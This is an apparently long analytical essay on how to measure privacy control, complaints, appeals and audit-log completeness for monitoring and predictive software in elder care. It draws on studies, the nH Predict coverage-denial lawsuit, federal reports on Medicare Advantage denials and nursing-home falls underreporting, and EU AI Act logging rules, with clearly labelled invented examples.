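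Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* were adamant that they should be able to turn monitoring on and off, for visitors' sake as well as their own. They also feared that children who knew too much about their activities would start talking about them no longer living at home. Someone with that fear might avoid pausing because their children would ask about the gap in the data. Participants also didn't want their families to know when they had visitors, which a time-stamped pause could reveal. Relatives don't need access to the detailed log, though auditors may.

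Berridge's informal survey of 42 adult-protection investigators in Washington State, in 2021, shows how little an absence of objections can mean. Forty had seen cameras in homes or care facilities, or believed that they were in use. Twenty-five were concerned that they didn't know whether a person had consented to a device or whether anyone had consulted her. Only one reported a person who had expressed discomfort with a device or had not wanted it. (The same silence makes complaint counts hard to interpret.)

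If no residents have paused a sensor, a care home can test whether they are content with it by offering pauses for two weeks, with a care visit in place of the sensor. If 15 of 60 residents accept, the earlier lack of pauses did not mean that everyone was content. Some people agree to whatever staff suggest, so staff could ask half the residents whether to switch the sensor off and the other half whether to leave it on. If most residents in both groups say yes, their answers are little evidence of whether they want the sensor.

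These measures don't work well for people with severe dementia. Meng and colleagues found that frustration with restrictive apps was common among people with mild impairment but almost absent from accounts of people with severe impairment. They caution against taking this as a sign of good design, because people may have lost the ability to object, lowered their expectations, or left the app to a caregiver. A lack of complaints can still reflect a real preference. One man with moderate impairment told them that the limited information would once have made him angry but now suited him.

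### When people pause often

Frequent pauses by a resident can mean that the resident is using their control, that the system is intrusive, or both. *Long-Term Adoption or Abandonment of Smart Technology*, a study of home care in China, describes a user whose voice-triggered alarm went off at random with a shrill sound. The user turned it off "secretly" when guests came and eventually abandoned it. The user had some control over the alarm, but needed that control mainly because the alarm worked badly. Unplugging a device or covering its lens may leave no record of a pause, so staff should note such acts when they find them.

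The timing of pauses helps to distinguish reactions to faults from ordinary use for privacy. Suppose residents pause the system 30 times in a month, and 24 of the pauses begin within ten minutes of a false alarm. The manager should repair the alarm first. If the monthly count then falls to about six, most of the earlier pauses were reactions to the fault. Pauses that begin before visits or baths and end as planned look much more like ordinary use for privacy, and the manager has no reason to want fewer of them.

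A falling pause count can also mean that residents have gained privacy. In *Acceptability of an In-home Multimodal Sensor Platform for Parkinson Disease*, participants asked for camera-free times and spaces, and 19 of 24 wanted no cameras in bathrooms. If a home removed its bathroom cameras, its count would no longer include the pauses residents used to make there. HEmiSPHERE's rules kept silhouette sensors out of bathrooms and bedrooms. When one woman began washing and dressing downstairs after her operation, the team removed the silhouette sensors there, so she no longer had any reason to pause them.

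### When a relative has to approve

Some systems let the older person ask for a change but leave the decision to someone else. Meng and colleagues studied 45 people with cognitive impairment, 22 of it mild, 12 moderate and 11 severe. They interviewed 31 of them and relied on seven doctors and seven relatives for the other 14. One man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder, but the app blocked the change until it had recognised a second person's face. One woman's son had chosen which of her settings could be on. Another man objected to his app's repeated prompts to consult his family, saying, "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity."

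The doctors in the study wanted such checks because they worried about people acting on bad advice from an app, and because they liked having an identifiable person who was accountable. Meng and colleagues accept that a second person can let someone with severe impairment carry on with an activity that would otherwise be unsafe. They object to applying the same rule to everybody, including people with mild impairment making routine choices. They seem clearly right about that, since a badly timed reminder can usually do little harm and a relative could correct it later.

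Relatives are also unlikely to be neutral about monitoring. Berridge describes a study that compared the views of older parents and their adult children on location tracking, motion sensors and web cameras. In every disagreement, the child favoured the technology, and all the children underestimated how well their parents could understand its basic functions. The study was small and qualitative, and it covered opinions about devices, not blocked pauses. But if the pattern is common, requiring a relative to approve each pause will mostly keep monitors on.

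A relative's approvals should be counted separately from the older person's own pauses. An operator could truthfully count each approval as human oversight, but it shifts control from the older person to the relative.

The home should log attempts as well as completed changes. If residents try to pause the monitor 40 times and the system blocks 30 attempts because no relative has approved them, a log of completed pauses contains only ten and omits the 75% that failed. It would also help to know how long people waited for approval, and whether turning the monitor on needs a second person too. Meng and colleagues give no such rates because they asked people to recall their experiences at a single point in time.

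They do propose measuring participation, such as how often users start an interaction, understand the output, contest it, and feel they have a say (which researchers measure with autonomy scales). A home should start measuring these while a resident's impairment is still mild. If it starts later and finds few blocked attempts, it won't know whether the system has become less restrictive or the resident has given up trying.

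## Complaints and appeals

Residents who can't switch a system off, or whose relatives won't approve a change, can still complain about it, and so can their families. The number of complaints in a home's register depends on how easily people can complain as well as on how much goes wrong, so it isn't enough to judge whether a home is good or bad.

### From harm to recorded complaint

A harm leads to a recorded complaint only if somebody notices it, traces it to the system, is able and willing to complain, and complains to staff who write it down. If each share covers only the harms that got past the previous step, the shares multiply:

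recorded complaints = harms × share noticed × share traced to the system × share complained about × share recorded

The table applies this to the two invented homes, with invented shares. It counts each wrong recommendation that staff accept as one harm.

| | Invented home B | Invented home A | Invented home A with easy complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations accepted per month | 90 | 20 | 20 |
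| Share noticed | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Share traced to the system | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share complained about | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Share recorded | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Recorded complaints per month | 1.35 | 0.3 | 2.7 |

In the first two columns, only 1.5% of harms reach the register. B, the worse home, records more complaints than A, but so few that it would record none in about one month in four. If A then makes complaining easy and records every complaint, it shows twice as many complaints as B, although fewer than a quarter as many errors get past its staff. An inspector who saw 2.7 complaints a month and didn't know what share of harms reached the register could infer 20 harms or 180.

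The model leaves out harm from wrong overrides, of which there are 18 a month at A and 90 at B. If these also caused harm and people complained about them at the same rates, A, where complaining is easy, would record about 5.1 complaints a month and B 2.7, so A would still look worse. In practice, people would probably trace fewer of these harms to the system, because a care worker made the final decision. The model also treats all harms alike. Families notice a fall or a hospital admission far more often than a needless check that woke someone at night, so a complaints register will contain too few of the small, frequent harms.

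Complaints are especially hard to trace to their cause when software is involved. Suppose a man's daughter learns that he went to hospital a day late and complains that the staff were slow. She doesn't know that the software had recommended letting him sleep, so the home files her complaint under "delay in care", and a later search for complaints about AI misses it. Whoever investigates a complaint could check whether a system's output preceded the event and record the answer. This could double the number of complaints linked to AI without any change in the care.

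### Retaliation and dementia

Complaints carry some information about quality. David Stevenson's *Nursing Home Consumer Complaints and Quality of Care* (2006) compared complaints about American nursing homes with inspection results and found that homes with more complaints tended to have more violations of care standards. This supports using complaints to decide where to inspect. It is weaker support for ranking homes by their own complaint registers, because the study used complaints made to outside authorities about care in general, not software.

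Fear of retaliation can keep residents from complaining, so a low number of complaints may not mean good care. Eilon Caspi's *They Make You Pay* (2023), written for the Long Term Care Community Coalition, an American advocacy group, draws on inspection reports in which nursing-home residents described this fear. A collection of cases can't show how common the fear is, but it is understandable in someone who depends on the same few people to take her to the toilet. US federal rules let nursing-home residents complain anonymously and without reprisal, but if only one resident on a corridor has a camera in her room, an anonymous complaint about it can easily be traced to her.

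If residents are most afraid to complain where care is worst, the worst home can have the fewest complaints. Consider two invented homes, A and B. Suppose residents at B come to expect slower help after complaining, and the share of traced harms they complain about drops from 0.2 to 0.04. Complaints at B then fall from 1.35 a month to 0.27, just below the 0.3 a month that A recorded before it made complaining easy.

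Residents with dementia may be unable to take any of the steps themselves, and their silence is hard to interpret, so somebody else has to notice and object. If 30 of a home's 60 residents can't complain for themselves and only ten of those have a regular visitor, the register covers at most 40 people, unless staff report errors themselves. A home should therefore give separate figures for residents who have nobody to speak for them, and arrange for an independent visitor to check on them. Relatives' complaints also leave gaps, because most relatives visit during the day and rarely see what a night-time recommendation led to.

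### nH Predict

Appeals against care decisions avoid some of these problems. The insurer has to tell the person about the decision and record any appeal, so fewer cases drop out at the first and last steps. The best-known dispute about an algorithm in this area concerns nH Predict, which estimates how much care older Americans will need after leaving hospital.

The patients belong to Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run as an alternative to the government's Medicare programme. The government pays the insurer a fixed monthly sum per member regardless of how much care the member needs, so the insurer saves money when stays are shorter. NaviHealth manages patients' care after they leave hospital for UnitedHealthcare and other insurers. A subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought NaviHealth in 2020 and, according to the Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents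 in AI coverage denial*, renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024.

KFF Health News' *Feds Rein In Use of Predictive Software That Limits Care* reports that nH Predict searches millions of medical records for patients with similar diagnoses, ages and existing conditions, and uses them to predict what care a new patient will need and for how long. UnitedHealth Group gives its fullest account of how it uses the tool in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool's output includes the expected length of stay, the intensity of therapy, likely gains in function, the risk of returning to hospital and the help the patient will need at home.

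According to the filing, about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 physician medical directors. Only these directors deny coverage, and they do so without relying on nH Predict. The filing also states that coordinators have not used the tool in any part of prior authorisation (the insurer's approval before care begins) since May 2023.

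The company acknowledges one use of the prediction that could affect coverage. Coordinators use it to help set the date for reviewing whether a patient still needs to be there, although they make the final choice of date. If the tool predicts 14 days for one patient and 21 for another with the same needs, and their reviews follow the predictions, the first patient faces a possible denial a week earlier. Even if a physician made every denial independently, the prediction would still have influenced who was denied and when.

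Staff targets could have made that influence much stronger. Citing internal documents, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* reports that naviHealth set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the projected days. It also reports that staff who missed the target risked discipline. This is a second-hand account from a newsletter critical of insurers. One per cent of a 20-day stay is under five hours, so the target presumably applied to an average over many patients. If the account is right, a coordinator who thought a patient needed another week had the authority to approve it, but doing so put her own job at some risk.

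Patients and their advocates told KFF Health News that coverage often ended on the day the tool had predicted. Ken Drost, 87, was recovering from hip surgery when his insurer, Security Health Plan of Wisconsin, moved to stop paying after 16 days, the number naviHealth had predicted. A match like this proves little by itself, since an accurate prediction would also match the date when patients are ready to leave. The evidence would be stronger if cut-offs clustered on the predicted date even when patients' own clinicians thought they should stay. An auditor could measure this if the insurer kept the prediction, the cut-off date and the clinicians' opinion for every stay.

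Drost's notice contained some of the same wording as one that UnitedHealthcare sent to Judith Sullivan, a 76-year-old in Connecticut who could walk only a few feet with help. Both notices stated that the plan's medical director had reviewed the case, but did not give the director's name or specialty or mention the conditions that would make it hard for the patient to manage at home. The physicians may have kept better records internally, but neither patient could tell from the notice alone what the physician had considered or which part of the reasoning to dispute.

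### The lawsuit

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs sued in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used the nH Predict algorithm in place of physicians to make coverage decisions. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the contract claims continue because the company's plan documents promise that clinical staff and physicians make those decisions.

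In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of what the plaintiffs wanted. The *Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) covers documents on how the company designed nH Predict, whether it meant the tool to replace physicians' decisions, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It also covers records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators, which could show whether the 1% target existed and how managers enforced it. The company does not have to disclose the source code. The order does not decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions.

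The plaintiffs argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the human review their plan had promised. Under that theory, a member could have lost money even if her own denial was medically correct. In August 2026, UnitedHealth asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which restricts lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs object that the request came too late. The court has not yet certified a class, which would let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of all affected members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives them until 31 December 2026 to request certification and puts the earliest trial date at about 6 December 2027.

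News reports often repeat the lawsuit's claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". HEALTH CARE un-covered explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. The 90% figure therefore can't serve as an error rate for the tool.

### The Senate subcommittee's findings

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. It found that UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022, while the company was introducing several forms of automation.

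In early 2021 the company tested an "auto authorization" model. According to committee minutes, reviewers handled cases faster and denied more of them. The explanation in the minutes was that the original reviewers had missed evidence against approval. That may be right, but denials would also rise if the tool pointed reviewers only to reasons for refusing, even if all the evidence it found was genuine. Someone would have to examine the extra denials independently to tell which happened.

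In April 2021 a committee approved a second system, "Machine Assisted Prior Authorization". A doctor or nurse still had to verify that the main evidence was acceptable, but in tests the system cut the average review by six to ten minutes. Reviewers may have saved time because they didn't have to search through files, or because they read less carefully, and the average time doesn't show which. The subcommittee warned that nurses and doctors may feel pressure to rubber-stamp a system's recommendations even if it can only recommend approval.

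One of the documents, a January 2022 presentation, described a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement while the patient was still in hospital. That sounds closer to a coverage decision than to the planning aid the company describes, but the presentation predates May 2023, when the company says coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorisation.

This evidence doesn't show how many denials automation caused. The subcommittee called the data troubling regardless of whether the decisions came from predictive technology or human discretion. The timing makes it reasonable to suspect automation, but the insurers' wish to save money could have led to both the automation and the denials.

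### The inspector general's figures

The most useful recent numbers come from *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG). It examined requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. The data are from June 2024 and cover 19 insurers with about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026).

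The insurers denied 12% of requests, with rates from 0.4% to 23%. Patients and their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and the insurers overturned 95% of those. At these rates, 10,000 requests would lead to 1,200 denials, 216 appeals and about 205 reversals, with 984 denials never appealed.

NaviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers that processed requests themselves denied 11%, and other contractors denied 9%. Insurers overturned 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

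The reversal figures are evidence of bad initial decisions, whether people or algorithms made them. LeadingAge's *New OIG findings underscore barriers to SNF care in Medicare Advantage* treats the reversals as evidence that algorithms or AI tools often get decisions wrong. But the inspector general's summary doesn't mention an algorithm, and the company says coordinators had stopped using nH Predict for these requests 13 months before June 2024. Becker's also reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, two settings in which the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. If the company's account is true, naviHealth could deny a great deal of care without the tool.

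A reversal rate near 100% also has more than one explanation. Hospitals may send incomplete paperwork and supply the missing pages on appeal. An insurer could also deny doubtful requests and give in to anyone who objects, since few people do. The inspector general concluded that insurers had initially denied some patients medically necessary care. Insurers don't simply reverse every denial that patients appeal, though. Henry's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* reports much lower reversal rates in the settings covered by a companion study, 43% for inpatient rehabilitation and 36% for long-term acute care hospitals.

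Insurers denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% from everyone else. Some of this gap may have a legitimate reason, and the inspector general asked the Medicare agency to investigate it. These residents are also likely to be among the least able to appeal.

### What appeals cannot settle

Let a be the share of denials that people appeal, v the share of appealed denials that reviewers overturn, and u the share of the unappealed denials that reviewers would have overturned if anyone had asked. Then:

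share of all denials that would be overturned = a × v + (1 − a) × u

Appeal statistics give the share of denials that people appeal (a) and the share of those that insurers overturn (v), but not the share of unappealed denials that would have been overturned (u). Lipschutz's *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* cites figures from the health research organisation KFF for all prior authorisation in Medicare Advantage in 2024. People appealed 11.5% of denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those, so a × v is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 9% of all denials. If none of the unappealed denials would have been overturned, u is 0 and the share for all denials is also about 9%. If all of them would have been overturned, u is 1 and the share is 9% plus 88.5%, or about 98%.

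The inspector general's nursing-facility figures narrow the range only slightly, to between 17% and 99%. The 0.2% and 90% in the Lokken complaint give a range of about 0.2% to almost 100%, if the 0.2% is a share of denials.

Insurers can argue, probably with some truth, that people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, which would make u lower than v. But people also fail to appeal because they are ill, confused or exhausted, and someone who is very ill may have an excellent case. Lipschutz describes an 82-year-old woman with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg whose plan first tried to end her nursing-facility coverage after seven days. She appealed six termination notices over six weeks, spending about 20 hours a week on the appeals, before she gave up and left. Her wounds worsened and she lost the leg. An advocacy group chose this case, so it isn't typical, but it shows why a patient's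 decision to stop appealing is poor evidence that she agreed with the plan.

Suppose independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of 100 unappealed denials and would overturn 40. Then u is about 0.4, and the share of all denials that would be overturned is about 45%, with a sampling range of roughly 36% to 53%. These 100 reviews would narrow the range of possible values from 89 percentage points to 17.

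Insurers could also improve their appeal figures without improving their decisions. According to the Senate subcommittee, a UnitedHealthcare working group explored using machine learning in December 2022 to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. This doesn't show that the company ever used such a model. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 100, and 80 of those appeals succeed. If the insurer could identify those 80 cases in advance and approve them, it would face only the 20 appeals that fail. Its reversal rate would fall from 80% to zero, but the 900 patients who never appeal would still be denied.

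### Measures that say more than a total

An access test estimates how many complaints never reach the register. A care home can ask residents, relatives and night workers to make test complaints through the ordinary channels, then count how many are recorded. If 12 of 20 are, the estimated share is about 60%, though with so few tests the true share could easily be anywhere from 40% to 80%. Staff should know that tests happen, but not when. The test can't measure fear of complaining, because the volunteers know they have permission to complain. To learn about that fear, someone from outside the home has to ask residents who they would tell about a problem and what they think would happen afterwards.

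Time to resolution, like the time to pause a sensor, should start with the person's first objection, and it should end when her care changes. Homes often record only the time until someone closed the file. If a home resolves eight complaints in three days each and leaves two open for three months, its average for closed complaints is three days, so it should report the open ones too. For appeals, an insurer should report how often the answer came before the patient had to pay or leave. Drost lost two appeals, and his insurer agreed to pay just before the third hearing. By then he had stayed another week at a cost of $2,624, and a patient without that money might have gone home.

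The share upheld is the number of complaints found justified divided by the number decided. Whoever decides a complaint must have had no part in the original decision, and withdrawn complaints should appear separately. Even then, a high share can mean that care is poor or that only people with overwhelming cases bother to complain. A lost appeal also doesn't prove that the denial was right. Sullivan, whose 18 extra days cost $10,406, lost two appeals and then lost before a judge, although her medical team agreed that she wasn't ready to go home.

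Tracking whether complaints recur for the same cause shows whether anyone learned from the earlier ones. Lipschutz reports that Acentra Health, which reviews Medicare appeals in 29 states, found that 27% of Medicare Advantage notices ending nursing-facility coverage were repeats within the same stay. One patient received 12 notices after winning earlier appeals. Acentra's reviewers disagreed with the plan in 77% of the repeat appeals. A count of successful appeals would include these cases without showing that patients had to keep winning the same argument. Under Medicare guidance in effect since January 2025, a plan that tries again to end coverage after losing an appeal should specify what has changed in the patient's condition. An auditor can compare that explanation with the patient's chart.

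A care home can also use each justified complaint to search for similar errors. Suppose a family at invented home B complains that staff let a feverish man sleep all morning, and the manager finds that staff were following the software's recommendation. She then checks the month's other recommendations to let someone sleep and finds that staff accepted 15 more that were wrong. She now knows about 16 of the 90 errors her staff missed, whereas her register shows one or two a month.

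## Audit completeness and use within the declared purpose

The software at invented home B kept a record of each recommendation, which is the only reason the manager could search a month of them for errors like the one a family had complained about. An auditor needs to know how many of these records are missing before trusting any other count. The records are much weaker evidence of whether a home used a system only for its declared purpose.

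### What an audit trail should contain

An audit trail is a set of linked records from which an outsider can reconstruct a system's output and how people responded. The table shows the seven items the trail needs for one recommendation at home A, an invented home where the software advised staff to let a feverish man sleep.

| Item | Entry at invented home A | What an outsider could not establish without it |
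|---|---|---|
| Input | Bed-sensor readings from 22:00 to 06:30 | Whether the sensor or the software was at fault |
| Output | "Let him sleep until 09:00", sent at 06:31 | What advice staff received |
| System version | Software release and settings in force that morning | Whether an update has since removed the fault |
| Viewer | The care worker, under her own login, at 06:50 | Whether anybody saw the advice in time |
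| Action | Rejected at 07:04 | Whether she followed the advice |
| Reason | Hot and confused, normally up by six | Why she rejected it |
| Result | Doctor called at 07:06, infection treated | Whether rejecting it changed his care |

The system version is easy to overlook. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, points out that suppliers change their models after release and deployers change the settings. The system an inspector examines may therefore differ from the one that runs the following week. This also applies to simple rules. A home that raises the temperature at which its monitor alerts a nurse has a different system, even though the software is the same.

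The result is probably the hardest item to collect, because it comes later and often from another organisation. The Dutch home-care team's audit trail ended at the notification because an outside care centre gave the team no feedback.

### Completeness per record and per event

Chaturvedi and colleagues found no shared metrics for accountability, so a home that reports "98% complete" may mean several things. Two definitions are especially easy to confuse:

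completeness per record = complete records ÷ records in the log

completeness per event = complete records ÷ events that should have left a record

Suppose a home's log contains 1,000 recommendations for one month, and 980 of them have all seven items. Completeness per record is 98%. But an independent counter in the devices shows 1,250 recommendations, so 250 are missing from the log. Completeness per event is 980 ÷ 1,250, or 78.4%.

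A supplier could advertise an even higher figure by counting items instead of records. If each of the 20 incomplete records lacks just one item, the log has 6,980 of the 7,000 items required for those 1,000 recommendations, or 99.7%. If the home deleted the 20 incomplete records, completeness per record would rise to 100%, while completeness per event would stay at 78.4%.

How much the gaps matter depends on which records are missing. At invented home B, staff override ten of the 100 wrong recommendations each month and accept the other 90. Suppose the log is missing exactly those 90 records and is otherwise accurate. Completeness per event is still 91%, but an auditor who checked every recommendation in the log would find only ten wrong ones, all caught by staff, and would conclude that B's staff catch every error.

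No accident would be that selective, but milder versions are plausible. A failing sensor can both cause wrong recommendations and stop sending records, and a manager who fears blame may delete the records of an incident. An auditor should therefore check how many gaps there are and how they are distributed by hour, device and resident.

### Checking the log against sources the home does not write

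The figure of 1,250 is useful only if the home can't edit it. It could come from counters inside the devices, the phone company's records of calls between a remote sitter and a nurse, ambulance and hospital records, or interviews with residents and relatives. The auditor picks a kind of event that two sources should both contain, matches the entries by person and time, and investigates any that appear in only one.

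An unmatched entry may be a repeated alert rather than a missing record. If a device resends alerts after losing its connection, 1,250 signals might represent only 1,100 events, and completeness per event would be 89%. A supplier's counter is independent of the home, but the supplier may not want to reveal failures, and a single outage can erase both the log and the count if they are on the same server. Numbering every output in sequence is a simple extra safeguard, because a jump from 416 to 418 reveals a missing record without a second source.

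When two sources are both incomplete, their overlap can still be used to estimate the total number of events. Suppose a home's log contains 40 falls, interviews with residents and relatives reveal 30, and 24 appear in both. The log contains 24 of the 30 falls from the interviews, or 80%. If it contains the same share of all falls, there were 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, including four that neither source has. The true number is probably higher, because a dramatic fall is likely to appear in both sources and a minor one may appear in neither.

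In *Risk Factors for Falls in Hospital In-Patients*, nurses and the hospital's reporting system had reported 51% of the falls, and researchers learned of the rest by interviewing patients before discharge. Interviews would work less well in care homes, where many residents have dementia and couldn't give such an account.

Another method compares two of the provider's own records. Graham, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy of Minimum Data Set Fall Assessments in Long-Term Care Residents*, wrote a program that searches clinic notes for descriptions of falls and compared its results with the formal assessments at 114 American facilities for veterans. When they checked the program against the charts of 200 patients, 99% of the falls it flagged were real. This method can find falls that staff described in a note but left out of the assessment, though not falls that nobody wrote down.

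### Falls missing from nursing-home records

The best evidence of how much self-reported records leave out comes from American nursing homes. They must complete a standard assessment of each resident, the Minimum Data Set, at regular intervals and when the resident goes into hospital. It includes questions about falls with major injury, such as a fracture. The hospital separately sends Medicare a claim for payment, which the nursing home has no part in writing.

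Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry (2020), in *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement*, linked hospital claims to nursing home assessments for 2011 to 2015. For each claim for a fall with major injury, they looked for the nursing home's assessment from the day of admission or the day before. They included only residents who returned to the same nursing home within a day of leaving hospital, so the home almost certainly knew what had happened. The homes had reported 57.5% of these 150,828 falls, with rates of 59.0% for white residents and 46.4% for others. The correlation between homes' published fall rates and the rates calculated from claims was only 0.22, where 1 would be perfect.

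The same homes reported 94.3% of the major-injury falls that residents had suffered in the month before they moved in. One would expect homes to report these falls less completely than falls that happened in their care, since staff learn of them second-hand. Sanghavi and colleagues suggest that admission paperwork may be more thorough, or that homes may leave out falls they could be blamed for, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

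Wrong entries may account for part of the gap. For long-stay white residents, homes had recorded any fall in 82.8% of cases, but a fall with major injury in only 64.5%. Some homes may have filled in the form before learning that a bone was broken. An auditor who checked only for empty boxes would count those records as complete.

Underreporting is also widespread. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, studied long-stay residents from 2011 to 2017 and found that 69.9% of homes had reported fewer than 80% of their major-injury falls. Homes that reported fewer than half of these falls had 1.2 hospital admissions for them per 100 residents, and homes that reported at least 80% had 1.3. Yet the published fall measure averaged 2.63 in the first group and 3.71 in the second, so families comparing those figures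 would have thought the first group much safer.

Homes reported 67.7% of serious pressure ulcers (bedsores) that led to hospital admission. In states where homes reported falls more fully, they tended to report pressure ulcers less fully. An auditor who finds one kind of record complete therefore can't assume that the others are complete.

HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) used a similar method for July 2022 to June 2023 and included people in private Medicare Advantage plans. Homes had failed to report 18,369 of 42,236 falls. The two studies selected falls differently, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but they show no sign of improvement over about a decade. HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023) had already found a worse gap among agencies that provide care at home, whose assessments left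 out 55% of such falls.

Nursing homes with the lowest published fall rates (0–2%) left out almost two-thirds of the falls that appeared in the claims, compared with about one-third for homes with rates of 5% or more. One large home in New York reported three of its 13 falls and had a published rate of 1.3%, well below the national average of 3.4%. The inspector general did not investigate why homes omitted falls, but the share of falls omitted ranged from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC, which suggests that training and inspection can improve reporting.

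The Medicare agency is developing a fall measure that combines claims data with the homes' own assessments. It also agreed to improve the assessment data and consider similar changes to other measures. But HHS OIG still lists both recommendations as unimplemented and expects an update in January 2027.

Software should do better than these assessments in one respect, because a fall detector can log its own alerts without anybody remembering to. But it can't log a fall it misses, and staff usually still have to supply the reason and the result. Hospital claims can be used to check only for serious harm, because smaller errors, such as wrongly letting someone sleep through breakfast, don't lead to a bill from an outside organisation.

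### Logs under the EU AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, events that help the provider monitor it after sale, and events that help the deployer monitor its operation.

The article lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record for other systems. A log for a system that predicts illness might therefore comply without recording who saw a warning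 or why they dismissed it.

Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26 gives deployers the same duty, according to the European Commission's text. Both articles allow other laws, especially data-protection law, to set a different period.

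Both duties also apply only to logs under the organisation's control. If a care home's logs are on the supplier's servers, the supplier may be the only one required to keep them. An inspector who visits the home may then find no logs to examine, unless the contract gives the home access.

The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a serious dispute. Gene Lokken's estate sued over nH Predict at least ten months after his injury. In a similar European dispute, a company that kept its logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them before anyone sued.

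Automatic logs also omit much of the evidence that people were in a position to act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. It calls for the reviewer's name, what she has authority to decide, what should trigger an intervention, whom she should alert, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

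### Measuring use beyond the declared purpose

The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines a system's intended purpose under the AI Act as the use that its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The declared purpose is the use that the home described to the people affected. If a supplier sells a bed sensor both for preventing falls and for assessing staff, a home that told its residents only about falls can use the sensor to assess staff without departing from the intended purpose, but it would be departing from the purpose it declared to residents.

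The share of data accesses tied to the declared purpose is one measure of whether a home uses residents' data as it said it would. Suppose people at a home open residents' movement histories 1,000 times in a month. An auditor compares each access with the care records and finds that 900, or 90%, came within a day after an alert or planned care review for the same resident. Many of the other 100 may be harmless, such as a nurse checking why a resident looks tired. But if one manager made 60 of them in the week before a disciplinary hearing, the auditor has reason to ask whether they were connected to the hearing.

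This method is slower than having staff choose a purpose from a menu, but much more informative. If "care" is at the top of the menu, staff will select it for nearly every access.

Counting accesses can also hide the largest transfers of data. Suppose 999 of the 1,000 accesses each cover one night of one resident's data and serve the declared purpose. The other access, which falls outside that purpose, exports 180 days of data on all 60 residents to the supplier to train a new model. Then 99.9% of accesses are within the declared purpose, but they account for only 999 of the 11,799 days of residents' data accessed, or about 8%.

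A breakdown of data accesses by role can show that the use of the data is changing. If managers' share of accesses rises from 5% to 30% within a few months, they may have started to use the data for something new, or they may have taken over care reviews from a nurse who left. Shared logins can make the breakdown meaningless.

Counting the new uses added without fresh consent requires a list of the original uses. Scottish Care's *Human Rights Priorities for AI in Social Care*, by Donald Macaskill, recommends a published register of each system, its purpose, the data it processes and the person accountable for it. An auditor can compare the register as it stood when a resident moved in with the current supplier contracts, software settings and list of data recipients. Suppose a home introduced a sensor to detect falls, then started using its data for a family app, staff performance reports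 and model training by the supplier. If residents gave fresh consent only for the app, the home added two of the three new uses without it.

Macaskill stresses that consent to care is not consent to model training, and that people should be able to agree to one and refuse the other. Separate consent may still be needed when names are removed. In one of his illustrations, a supplier wants to train on care plans without names, but the details might still identify people in a small island community.

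All these measures are limited because a log can show who opened the data but rarely why. Suppose a manager opens the night's sensor data ten minutes after a resident falls. She may want to prevent another fall, find out how long the care worker took, or prepare for an angry call from the resident's son. The log entry would be the same in each case, and she may have all three aims at once.

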